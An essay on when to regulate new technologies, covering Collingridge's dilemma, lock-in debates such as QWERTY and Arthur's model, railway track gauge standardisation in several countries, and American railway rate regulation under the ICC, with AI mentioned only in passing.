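# Early Rules, Early Market Structure and Lock-In, with Lessons for the Timing of AI Safety Measures

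## The timing problem and how to measure lock-in

New technologies reach the public before anyone knows how people will use them. A government can write rules early, when it knows little, or wait until harms appear, by which time firms, customers and workers have adapted to the technology. This is the timing problem in technology regulation. Governments faced it with railways, the telephone, radio, the internet and genetic engineering, and now face it with artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Chesterman argues in *When to Regulate AI* that the question for emerging technologies is when to regulate, not whether.

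People disagree about the answer partly because either choice can be a mistake that takes decades to reverse. Economists have also argued since the 1980s about how often anything in a market economy gets stuck, rather than just lasting a long time.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, he argued, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote, in a passage Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing the design and use of cars would have been easy, but nobody could have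 foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. A British Royal Commission studied the risks of motor cars in 1906, but Chesterman notes that it worried most about the dust they threw up.

Collingridge called the late stage entrenchment. As a technology becomes entrenched, other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. People also acquire a stake in it. *The Social Control of Technology* drew on cases such as nuclear power. Genus and Stirling list the features Collingridge thought made a technology especially hard to redirect: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

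He did not expect better forecasting to help. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can both discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply. Two legal devices fit this advice. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Legislators write a trigger-based rule in advance, but it takes effect only when a stated condition is met.

Croy has a good objection to this. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. A person who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring it, so following the advice takes some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees, since the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

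Later experience mostly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as through exhaust fumes. Regulators usually acted late in those cases but caught up. They had much more trouble when the mechanism of harm was new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. They also struggled with technologies too diffuse to have clear boundaries, among which the article includes artificial intelligence. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The dilemma is probably best read as a tendency that is stronger for some technologies than for others.

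Collingridge describes the early trouble as ignorance and the late trouble as rigidity, but he leaves out what happens when a government acts in ignorance anyway, which matters more for policy. Its rule may be mistaken, and a rule can become as rigid as an industry because firms invest in complying with it, officials build careers on administering it, and those it shelters from competition lobby to keep it. A country can therefore end up with a mistaken rule that nobody can repeal or an industry that nobody can govern. People who urge early action because industries become rigid tend to overlook that rules do too, while those who urge patience because statutes become rigid tend to assume that a grown industry will still submit to one.

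### The basic terms

An early rule is a law, regulation or official standard that a government adopts before anyone knows a technology's main uses and harms. A school that bans smartwatches the week the first pupil wears one has made an early rule on a small scale. Early market structure is the number, size and connections of the firms that form around a new technology before governments regulate it specifically. For example, two delivery apps might sign up nearly every restaurant in a town during their first year.

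A permissive rule protects an industry from liability, tax or regulation, as when a council lets cafés put tables on the pavement and bars claims from people who trip over them. Governments often leave a market alone by passing such a rule, so "no regulation" can be a law with its own beneficiaries.

Path dependence is the lasting influence of early, partly accidental events on later outcomes. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) gives the harmless example of somebody who parts their hair on the left one day, on a whim, and does so for life. Lock-in is a narrower term for an arrangement that persists after people widely recognise its faults, because changing it is too expensive or difficult, or because somebody can block the change. A family is locked in if they all dislike a messaging app but stay on it because the grandparents and the football club use it. The contacts and habits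 they have already committed to the app are its installed base, a term that also covers equipment and contracts. The app has a network effect because it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it.

### Do markets get stuck?

The modern argument about lock-in first drew wide attention through David (1985), *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The paper traced the standard keyboard to the 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were hardly more than 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rival designs that did not need the arrangement were coming onto the market. Then touch typing appeared, and instructors taught it on the QWERTY layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists more reason to learn the layout. Changing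 the keyboard on other machines was cheaper than retraining typists, so their makers adopted QWERTY, and by the mid-1890s it was the industry standard. David thought the industry had chosen the wrong system, and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, set out a general model of such contests, which he had first circulated in a 1983 working paper and which David had cited. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. In one version the payoffs to each new buyer look like this:

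| Previous adoptions of that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer takes A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. That raises A's payoff and leaves B's at 4, so the second buyer has even more reason to take A, and so does everyone after. For the ninety-first buyer, A's payoff is 19, while B's would have been 31 had the earlier buyers chosen it, even though each buyer chose the higher payoff available at the time. Arthur concluded that random early events can lock an economy into a path that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily change.

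Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the table leaves out anyone with a reason to intervene. An owner of B could discount it to early buyers and recover the money later. If payoffs rise evenly between the table's entries, discounts worth 63 in total bring in the first twenty buyers. After that, each buyer of B gets at least the 10 that a lone buyer of A would get, so no further discounts are needed. Over a hundred buyers the payoffs sum to 1,885 with B and 1,495 with A, a difference several times the cost of the discounts. The owner of A can offer discounts too, but has less to gain from winning.

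They also challenged the evidence, finding that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had supervised the Navy study and that other tests showed little or no advantage for the Dvorak layout. In their other favourite case, Sony's Betamax video format had a two-year lead over VHS but lost because customers cared that VHS tapes ran longer. Laboratory work points the same way. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, recounts experiments from 2009 in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

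On the keyboard itself the critics did well. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, who is sympathetic to David, accepts that switching layouts would cost more than it is worth, and cites an estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. His answer on the general question is about foresight. The owner of B can only subsidise early buyers if he knows the bottom row of the table, and with a new technology he usually does not. (Puffert's own model of railway gauges rests on the same point.)

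The two camps disagree partly about definitions. *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis 1995) and the later entry distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, the early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, people regret the choice, but they could not have known better at the time and it is now costly to change. In the third, people failed to take a better, affordable alternative that was available. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as a market error, and they doubt that anyone has documented a case. But the second degree, which they grant is common, is still a problem for a government deciding when to act, because the outcome is bad and expensive to fix, and nobody knew this when it was cheap to avoid. This is Collingridge's dilemma in the vocabulary of economics.

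Liebowitz and Margolis's comments on law bear even more directly on timing. Their defence of markets depends on someone being able to buy the better outcome and profit from it. Legislation has no close equivalent, since dollars and votes do not convert neatly into one another, and they say they are less confident that law escapes path dependence. Taken at face value, the argument favours leaving markets alone, because it implies that an industry's mistakes are easier to undo than a legislature's. They do report one contrary study, in which Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein found that the first version of a provision in American states' limited liability company statutes was not especially likely to become the standard one. But fifty states copying and varying each other's laws are much more like a market than one national parliament is.

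### Time, cost and completeness of correction

The age of a rule or product doesn't show whether it is locked in, because good ones last as well as bad ones. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is very old in most countries, and hardly anyone wants to get rid of it. A more informative measure is how long a rule or product lasts after people have noticed a fault in it.

Collingridge's test for an easily corrected decision gives two measures for that period. Time to correction is the number of years from the first widely recognised fault to the change that removed it. Cost of correction is the money, litigation and lost service that the change involved. A third measure, completeness of correction, is how much of the old arrangement was gone a decade after the change, and how much had survived or returned. It is needed because a reform can succeed on paper and fail in practice.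 For example, an industry that a government breaks up may have consolidated again ten years later.

These measures require some judgement about when a fault became widely recognised. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right about QWERTY, there was no fault to recognise and so no delay to measure, even though nearly every English-language keyboard still uses a layout from the 1870s. Where a fault has not yet been corrected, the time so far is only a minimum estimate of the delay.

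Britain's small coal wagons, which Puffert describes, illustrate these measures and also how rarely a case is purely one of rules or of markets. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the wagons as relics in 1915, and they ran until after the Second World War, so correction took more than thirty years. The historian Scott estimates that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs for this traffic by about 56 per cent. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, but Scott replied that few customers benefited from those. The cost of correction was enormous if it includes the nationalisation of the railways and coal mines that preceded it. The correction appears to have been largely complete, since the small wagons disappeared quickly after nationalisation.

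Collieries owned many of the wagons, which had suited everyone in the mid-nineteenth century. Regulation then protected the owners by obliging the railways to haul even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The rule grew out of the market structure and then preserved it long after the reasons for either had gone, so the case is hard to assign to one side of the timing problem.

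Most cases involve some of this. Rules affect which firms survive, and the survivors press for the next rules, sometimes to the point of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Firms also move early because they expect rules, so timing is partly a race between policymakers and industry. In a tangled case, it helps to ask which part, once changed, allowed the rest to change. For the coal wagons, it was property rights. Scrapping a few wagons at a time saved the railways little, and the law made scrapping all of them too expensive until the state owned both the railways and the wagons.

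## Installed equipment and the railway track gauge

Britain's collieries kept their small wagons because of the law and the way the wagons were owned. Track gauge, the distance between the inside faces of a pair of rails, is a simpler case, in which the main obstacle to change was equipment already in the ground. It also allows a fairer comparison of early rules with early market structure than most technologies do, because governments chose the gauge in some countries and private companies chose it in others, at about the same time and with much the same British engineering to copy.

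Trains built for one gauge cannot normally run on another. Where two gauges meet, at a break of gauge, passengers have to change trains and workers have to move freight from one train to the other. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, reports that each break on American railways in the 1850s delayed through freight by a full day. By the 1870s companies had a faster method, lifting each wagon with a steam hoist and changing the wheels underneath. But this required yards full of spare wheels at every break, and the mismatched wagons damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

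These costs came from having several gauges rather than a bad one. Most railway engineers today would prefer a gauge slightly broader than the common 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 mm), but they don't think the loss is large. Nearly 60 per cent of the world's railways use that gauge. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) traces it to the coal lines near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson first experimented with steam locomotives. When Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he kept the gauge he knew and added half an inch to give the wheels more room. His rivals for the contract had planned on 5 feet 6 inches. Stephenson and his pupils used his gauge on other lines in Britain and on the Continent, and visiting American engineers took it home.

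### Gauges chosen by governments

In the late 1830s and 1840s, four governments chose gauges broader than the common one. The Netherlands chose 1,945 mm, Spain 1,672 mm, the German grand duchy of Baden 1,600 mm and Russia 1,524 mm. The engineers they commissioned, like many British engineers at the time, thought broader track was more advanced. The often-repeated story that Russia chose its gauge to keep out invading armies is false. These rules were early, since probably only Baden foresaw that railways would soon take international trade away from ships and barges. Baden tried to persuade its neighbours to adopt its gauge, but they preferred the common one.

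All four governments came to regret the choice, but at very different stages of construction. The Dutch were losing transit trade to Belgium, whose railways connected with Germany's on a common gauge. Belgian lines were also spreading over the border and threatening to take domestic trade. When Prussia showed interest in a common-gauge link to Amsterdam and Rotterdam in the early 1850s, the Netherlands converted. Baden converted in 1854–55, just as it began a new wave of building.

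Spain and Russia, at the edges of the continent, exchanged little traffic with its centre, so their gauges caused them few problems until they had built large networks. Russia met the problem in the 1860s, when its main network reached Russian-ruled Poland, which had adopted Stephenson's gauge in 1839. Spain's choice mattered little until it joined the European Union's economy, by which time conversion would have cost an estimated 5 billion US dollars. Spain has since built its high-speed lines to the common gauge to link with France, so it now has two gauges. During routine maintenance on the old lines, engineers have been installing sleepers that can take either gauge, which will make a later conversion cheaper.

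Because they traded with their neighbours, the Netherlands and Baden saw that choosing a different gauge had been a mistake while they still had little track to move. Spain and Russia were more isolated and did not notice the problem as early. The Dutch gauge was much further from the common one than Russia's, so the original Dutch choice was no wiser.

### Gauges chosen by companies

Britain and North America left the choice mostly to private companies. Parliament briefly specified Stephenson's gauge in the acts authorising new railways. But Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, was convinced that railways needed 7 feet, and he built the line west from London to that gauge. He expected its territory to be self-contained, with little need to exchange traffic with other lines. By 1845 breaks of gauge were a public grievance. Parliament investigated, then restricted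 the spread of Brunel's gauge beyond the Great Western system without making the company convert. The company laid a third rail on its main routes so trains of both gauges could use them, and converted gradually between 1868 and 1892.

North America had more variety. Puffert's companion article, *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, divides the eastern half of the continent in the mid-1860s into nine regions, each with a prevailing gauge different from its neighbours'. Gauges were sometimes chosen for slight reasons. Ohio got 4 feet 10 inches because the promoters of an early line bought a surplus locomotive, reportedly for its whistle, and built the track to fit. In 1865 a train starting from an average point on the network could reach only 18 per cent of the continent's track without a break of gauge. That share rose to 42 per cent by 1870 and 90 per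 cent by 1890.

Railway companies made this change without a government order, as demand for long-distance freight grew, especially for Midwestern grain, and they found ways to coordinate. In 1866 the New York Central and the Michigan Central offered to pay a railway in Ontario that lay between them to add a third rail at their gauge. In 1869 the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three trunk routes across Ohio and narrowed them. Each conversion made it more profitable for neighbouring lines to convert. Even so, in a "narrow gauge fever" from 1871 to 1883, promoters built over 20,000 miles of track 3 feet or 3 feet 6 inches wide, mostly because they had unrealistic hopes of saving money.

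Puffert's dates give a rough time to correction for each network:

| Network | Who chose the gauge | Costs widely recognised | Conversion | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Government | By the early 1850s | 1850s | A few years |
| Baden | Government | By 1854 | 1854–55 | A few years |
| United States and Canada | Companies | 1860s | 1866–86 | About 20 years |
| Great Western, Britain | Company | 1845 | 1868–92 | 47 years |
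| Spain | Government | Late twentieth century | New high-speed lines only | Decades so far |
| Russia | Government | 1860s | None | About 160 years so far |

The fastest and slowest corrections both followed government choices, so who made the choice explains little. The dates are judgements, and measuring the American case from the 1850s, when each break of gauge already delayed shippers by a day, would add about ten years. The table also leaves out problems that never arose. Governments on the Continent made sure that their domestic railways shared a gauge, so most of their breaks were at frontiers, while American shippers faced breaks inside the country, including in Ohio.

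### Puffert's model

Arthur's theory of lock-in deals with buyers who care how many people use a technology overall. Puffert reworked the theory for railway companies, which care mainly about the gauge of neighboring lines.

His model has 256 local companies on a 16-by-16 grid, each of which builds one line. They build in random order, except that a site next to an existing line is ten times as likely to come up as an isolated one. There are two gauges, broad and narrow, and each company picks the gauge G with the higher value:

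V(G) = D(G) + E(G)

D is the company's technical preference. Engineers disagree, so Puffert gives each company a random number L between −0.5 and +0.5, which is how much more it values the narrow gauge than the broad one. E is the network benefit:

E(G) = μM(G) + νN(G)

M is the number of neighbouring lines that use the gauge, and N is the number of lines in the connected network that the company would join. Puffert's baseline values are μ = 1.0 and ν = 0.08. One neighbour is therefore worth at least 1.08, about twice the strongest possible technical preference, so a company with a single built neighbour always adopts its gauge. Only companies with no built neighbours follow their engineers' preference, and they also give a little weight to nearby lines that they expect to connect with later.

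Once all 256 lines exist, a company converts if the network benefit of the other gauge exceeds that of its current gauge by more than the conversion cost C, which Puffert sets at 10. If a company has three neighbours of each gauge, their effects cancel out, and it converts only if the other network is larger by more than 125 lines (10 divided by 0.08).

In Puffert's sample run, building ends with one broad-gauge network of 160 lines and two narrow-gauge networks, one of 15 lines in the north and one of 81 in the south. The northern network has 145 fewer lines than the broad one, a difference worth 11.6, and all its companies convert. The southern network has 79 fewer lines than the broad one, a difference worth only 6.3, and all but one of its companies keep the narrow gauge. The continent ends up with 176 broad lines and 80 narrow ones, with a lasting break between them.

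He then ran it again with the same random numbers but shifted the range of L by one ten-thousandth, to between −0.4999 and +0.5001. This moved one company's preference from just below zero to just above it, so the company chose narrow instead of broad. Companies that built next to it copied the choice, and their lines connected the narrow networks in the north and south. In the first run, their lines had connected two broad networks in the west and east. The combined narrow network became the largest, and every broad-gauge company eventually converted to narrow, whereas the first run had left the continent mostly broad.

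Puffert picked this run because it is dramatic, but he also ran the model 1,600 times. Building alone produced a single gauge in only 0.2 per cent of runs, but after conversions 79 per cent of runs ended with one. The first line had a lasting influence, as its gauge became the standard in 57 per cent of a further set of about 600 runs, while the other gauge did in 24 per cent.

In one variation that matters for timing, he changed the cost of conversion. Every run ended in a single gauge when conversion was free, compared with 79 per cent of runs at the baseline cost and 47 per cent at one and a half times that cost. Real conversion costs also varied. American crews could easily shift rails spiked to wooden cross ties, whereas the Great Western had laid most of its rails on lengthwise timbers buried in the ground.

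In the other variation, early companies all build broad, but opinion then changes and every later company strongly prefers narrow, by as much as five neighbours are worth. If the change comes after 64 lines, a quarter of the network, narrow ends up with 57 per cent of all lines on average. If it comes just eight lines later, narrow gets 28 per cent. This is the Collingridge dilemma with a deadline, though the deadline depends on parameters that Puffert chose rather than measured. He admits that fitting the model to history is hard, but most of the results hardly changed when he made technical preferences ten times stronger, which is reassuring.

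A narrow-gauge company on the border that converts alone gains about 7.7, less than the cost of 10. If all 80 stranded narrow-gauge companies convert together, each gains a connection to 176 more lines, worth about 14, and all of them come out ahead. The broad-gauge companies would together gain the same total, so they could afford to contribute. The network stays divided only because nobody organises the change. Puffert finds that in practice nothing like a coalition of all the railways ever formed, and payments between companies were rare. The usual solution was common ownership, as when the Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines across Ohio.

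### Australia's rising bill

Puffert's clearest case of institutional failure involves separate governments, which cannot take each other over. In the early 1850s the colony of New South Wales chose a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt it too. New South Wales then got a new chief engineer, who preferred 4 feet 8½ inches. Victoria had already ordered equipment from Britain for the broader gauge, so it asked the British colonial administration to intervene, but the administration refused on the principle of laissez-faire.

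In 1853, when breaks of gauge were still a distant prospect, removing the difference in gauge would have cost an estimated £15,000 to £20,000. The estimate rose to £2.4 million by 1897, when the breaks were becoming costly, and to £12.1 million in 1913, at least 600 times the first figure. In the meantime, each colony kept laying track to its own gauge, and the railway administrations argued for decades over how to divide the cost.

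The national government eventually bypassed the problem by sponsoring new standard-gauge routes between the state capitals from 1957 to 1982. In the 1990s Victoria and South Australia converted their most important lines. Counting from 1897, linking the capitals took 85 years, and Australia still had three regional gauges in 2001. Governments chose every gauge, but the failure came in 1853, when the one authority above them all declined to make a rule that would have cost almost nothing at the time.

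### The American South in 1886

The South was the last large American region to convert, and it did so in two days. At the start of 1886 most of its track was still 5 feet wide, while about 95 per cent of track in other regions was in the standard gauge or one compatible with it. Trains stopped on the evening of 30 May, and over the next 36 hours crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. Traffic resumed on 1 June. The new gauge, 4 feet 9 inches, was close enough to the standard for trains to run through.

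The railways that agreed to this belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which fixed freight rates and shared out traffic. They made the decision at its annual convention in July 1885, and in February 1886 they set the date. Gross puts the total cost at $1.2 million or more in the money of the time. The Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific railway spent about 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks of gauge, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years.

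If conversion paid that well, why had the companies not done it before? Gross's answer is close to Puffert's arithmetic. Suppose one railway runs from the border to a town, and a second continues from there into the interior. If the first converts alone, the break in gauge only moves from the border to the town. If the second converts alone, it adds a second break. Either both convert or neither does, and someone has to bring them together. Gross adds that competing routes pass the savings on to shippers and so cannot recover the cost of the work. In his model, competing railways therefore never convert together, but colluding ones may.

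Gross measured the effects using the records that the cartel kept to police its traffic shares, which cover freight on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities between 1883 and 1890. Ships avoided the breaks of gauge, so they provided a comparison. Because a break costs the same however long the journey, he expected the largest effects on short routes. The railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent on the shorter routes. On the longer routes it fell from 23 to 19 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But total shipments grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones, so the railways had taken freight from the steamships without increasing the total. Of the 468 cartel rates that Gross compared between March 1886 and July 1887, nearly all stayed the same, and the few that changed went up slightly.

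Investors seem to have understood who would benefit. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the largest southern railway, had risen 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's overall movement. Shares in railways deep inside the region showed no such gain.

Concentration thus helped the correction but kept most of its gains from shippers, who got through trains but no lower rates. The evidence is stronger for the effect on shippers, because the rates are documented, though Gross allows that shipments might have grown after his records end. The cartel's role in the correction is less certain. Nobody can observe the South without a cartel, and two large lines to the Midwest, the Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio, had already converted on their own in 1881 and 1885. Gross accepts that the others might have followed eventually, though later and more slowly,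 so the cartel probably made the conversion faster and larger.

### The European Union and Finland

The EU is now trying to remove breaks of gauge by regulation. Its *Union guidelines for the development of the trans-European transport network* (2024) require new lines on the main European routes to take 1,435 mm trains. Countries with a different gauge have two years to assess, using a cost-benefit analysis, whether to convert their existing lines on the major corridors, and must draw up a migration plan a year later "where relevant". The European Commission can grant a temporary exemption for a new line that fails a cost-benefit test. Like Parliament's treatment of Brunel's gauge, the law mainly stops the installed base from growing and leaves most existing track unchanged.

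Finland, whose railways began under Russian rule, uses a gauge of 1,524 mm. The Commission originally proposed the common gauge for all new lines, and the Finnish transport minister, Timo Harakka, objected publicly, as the trade news site Railfreight reported in *Full migration to standard gauge out of the picture for Finland*. The ministry's April 2023 study found that changing the gauge would not be worth the cost on transport grounds alone, according to Trackopedia's *change of gauge judged not cost effective*. The study did not rule out a change for other reasons, such as security of supply.

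Those reasons have since become stronger. Kuukasjärvi (2026), writing on behalf of the transport ministry in *The European track gauge in Finland*, explains that Finland has closed its border with Russia and joined NATO. In Puffert's terms, the old gauge lost much of its network benefit when traffic to the east stopped, while the cost of conversion stayed as high as before. Under a plan called Rail Nordica, the government would extend the European gauge from the Swedish border to the port of Kemi and possibly on to Oulu and Rovaniemi. Kuukasjärvi gives an estimated construction cost of €1.5 billion for the whole scheme and says that building could start in phases from 2028. The purpose is mainly military, and the ministry expects rather low commercial demand.

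The plan would not convert the old network. *Övergång till europeisk spårvidd i norra Finland, teknisk utredning*, a technical study of the northern lines, considered adding European-gauge track and left the gauge of the existing track unchanged. Finland would then have two gauges, as Spain does. Bye (2026) reports in *After 38 years* that passenger trains between northern Finland and Sweden resumed in August 2026 after 38 years, but travellers still have to change at Haparanda, on the Swedish side.

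Even planning the line is expensive. The government had set aside €61 million, and the ministry wanted €107 million, according to the regional newspaper Kaleva's editorial *Kaikki pumppuihin pohjoisessa* (2026). In September 2026 ministers authorised a further €46 million, which lets planning start on the stretches to Oulu and Rovaniemi and is a condition for hundreds of millions of euros in EU support, as Saarela (2026) reports in *Rail Nordican edistäminen pääsee hyvin alkuun*. Ministers have not yet committed to building the line. In its editorial *Pohjoisen ratahanke etenee, mutta kiskotien rakentaminen ei ole vieläkään varmaa* (2026), the newspaper Lapin Kansa expects that decision in about two years.

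## Protected interests and American railway rate regulation

American railway rate regulation consisted of little more than statutes and an office in Washington, so ending it, unlike changing a track gauge, required no construction. It still lasted from 1887 to 1980, and official reviews repeatedly found it harmful during at least the last 25 of those years. It survived largely because each time Congress extended it, another group of firms or towns came to depend on it.

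### The act of 1887

In the 1880s shippers, the farmers and businesses that sent freight, complained about unequal prices as much as high ones. Railways gave large customers secret rebates. Rival lines formed pools, dividing traffic or earnings to avoid undercutting one another. Short hauls often cost more than long ones over the same track, because railways cut prices between cities with several lines and made up the money at places with only one. The Wabash railway charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer.

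Illinois had outlawed such pricing, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year. It banned rebates, pools and, in similar circumstances, charging more for a short haul than a long one. Railways had to publish their rates and keep them reasonable, and a new Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) would hear complaints. The ban on pools covered the southern cartel that had organised the gauge conversion months before.

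The Interstate Commerce Act came late in the railways' development. The industry was almost sixty years old and had about 150,000 miles of line, and a decade of state laws and lawsuits had made its harms familiar. The act was also weak at first. In 1897 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, that the ICC had no power to set rates. Another ruling that year left the short-haul clause with almost no force.

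### Later extensions

Congress gave the ICC real power in 1906, when the Hepburn Act let it set maximum rates after a shipper complained. In 1910 Congress also let it suspend a new rate while it investigated, mainly to stop increases from taking effect in the meantime. Shippers now had a tribunal that could lower their bills, and merchants' associations in many cities hired specialists to argue before it. Because a city's trade depended on how its rates compared with those of nearby cities, its merchants had a stake in the whole rate structure as well as their own rates.

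After running the railways during the First World War, the federal government wanted them to earn enough to stay in business. The Transportation Act of 1920 required the ICC to aim for a fair return and gave it control of minimum rates, mergers, new lines and abandonments. It also allowed pools again if the ICC approved. The act protected weak railways from price cuts by strong ones. Towns on unprofitable branch lines could now get a hearing before they lost their trains, and shipping companies could object to the ICC about low rail rates.

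The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 extended the system to trucking. Railways supported it because trucks were taking their traffic. Existing trucking firms received operating certificates almost automatically, while new firms had to show that the public needed their service, usually over the objections of would-be competitors. The established truckers therefore became some of the system's firmest defenders, along with the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. Firms bought and sold certificates, so protection from competition had a market price.

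It is fair to call this an early rule for trucking. Although the country already had more than three million trucks, long-distance trucking was still young and the interstate highways were two decades away. Congress had designed the system for an industry with a few owners and enormous fixed costs, but anyone with a truck could haul freight. In a dissertation on trucking regulation, Sequin concluded that the ICC had created monopolies without requiring efficient service or reasonable rates. He also found that railways were so slow to see the threat from trucks that they did not protest when the ICC adopted rate policies that cancelled the railways' cost advantage.

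Congress exempted trucks carrying farm products, and when it brought barges under the ICC in 1940 it exempted most of their bulk cargo. By 1975 the ICC regulated all railway activity but only about 44 per cent of trucking and 15.5 per cent of inland water transport, according to an estimate in GAO's *Railroad Regulation* (1990), a review by Congress's audit office. Railways had the heaviest fixed costs of the three industries and the least freedom to respond to competition from the other two.

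### Cheaper grain for the South-East

A case about chicken feed involved these interests. The South-East did not grow enough grain for its livestock and bought more from the Midwest. By 1960 truckers carried an estimated 60 per cent of this grain. They delivered other goods to the Midwest and carried grain on the return trip, sometimes charging little more than the cost of fuel. The farm exemption kept their grain rates outside the ICC's control.

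The Southern Railway ordered 500 aluminium hopper cars, nicknamed Big Johns, that could each carry over 100 tons. Five of them could move a 450-ton shipment that took nine conventional cars. In 1961 Southern proposed to cut its rates for such shipments by an average of 60 per cent. Peck's 1964 opinion in *Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pac. Ry. Co. v. United States* gives the formula as 42 cents a ton for terminal services plus 0.573 cents a ton for each mile, with a minimum charge of $2.40 a ton. The minimum applied to journeys shorter than about 346 miles ((240 − 42) ÷ 0.573).

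Grain from ports on the Ohio and Mississippi rivers travelled further to the main markets than grain that came by barge to ports on the Tennessee River. A 400-mile haul would cost $2.71 a ton, or 0.68 cents a mile, while a 200-mile haul would cost the minimum, or 1.2 cents a mile. Warehouse owners on the Tennessee River protested, as did barge operators, the grain companies Cargill and Archer-Daniels-Midland, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency. The governors of the southern states and the Secretary of Agriculture sided with the railway.

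The ICC suspended the rates before they could take effect in August 1961, and Southern agreed to extend the suspension during the hearings, which took 139 days and produced 15,815 pages of testimony. In January 1963 the three commissioners responsible for the case found the rates lawful, but in April the full Commission reopened it. Meanwhile, a barge line had sued to block the rates, fearing they would put it out of business. In *Arrow Transportation Co. v. Southern Railway Co.* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only the ICC could suspend a rate, and for no more than seven months. The new rates began that May, 21 months late.

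In July the eleven commissioners voted against them, with the original three dissenting. The majority praised the cars as "a major breakthrough in the control of cost", but held that the minimum charge gave an undue preference to the Ohio and Mississippi ports and that the rates were too low to cover their costs. They said a 16 per cent increase would correct this.

Peck's court annulled the order in May 1964. The law forbade unequal treatment only where conditions were similar, and the long-distance truckers who made low rates necessary on the Ohio and Mississippi had no counterpart on the Tennessee. The Commission had also assumed that a Big John would travel no more in a year than an ordinary hopper car (a figure of 20,852), although Southern's exhibit showed 60,212 in actual use. The protesters and the ICC appealed, and the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1965.

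Some accounts overstate the damage. Even with the increase the ICC wanted, Southern's rates would have been 53 per cent below the old ones, and Southern had agreed to part of the delay. But Southern still spent years in litigation because it wanted to use better equipment to lower its prices. Its opponents relied on a ban on undue preference, which Congress wrote in 1887 to protect towns from railway monopolies, and on the suspension power, which Congress added in 1910 mainly to stop rate increases. In another case, the ICC ordered railways to cancel rate cuts on 66 routes for carrying truck trailers on flat cars after two shipping lines protested. The railways sued, and Judge Hincks heard the case.

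### Whom did the Commission serve?

Much of the modern idea of regulatory capture grew out of arguments about the ICC. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railways themselves wanted federal control because their pools kept collapsing. His best evidence is the Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on rebates. The Pennsylvania Railroad helped to draft it because rebates to powerful customers were draining its income. The acts of 1887 and 1906 support his argument less well. Congress banned pools in 1887, though many executives wanted courts to enforce them, and most railways fought the Hepburn Act of 1906. Kolko is right that some railway leaders influenced some of the laws, but he tends to treat support for one clause as support for the whole system.

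The economist George Hilton was less interested in what the executives wanted, and argued in a 1966 article that the act supported a cartel whatever its drafters intended. A cartel fails when members cheat with secret discounts, and published rates make discounts easy to detect. Paul MacAvoy's *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965) supports this for the early years, finding that rates between Chicago and the east coast were steadier after 1887 until the court defeats of the 1890s. Control of minimum rates from 1920 and of entry into trucking from 1935 fits the argument even better. The grain case fits only partly, because the ICC blocked a price cut but did so on behalf of barge lines and river ports. American railways also earned only 1.2 per cent on their investment in 1975, which is unusually low for an industry that has captured its regulator.

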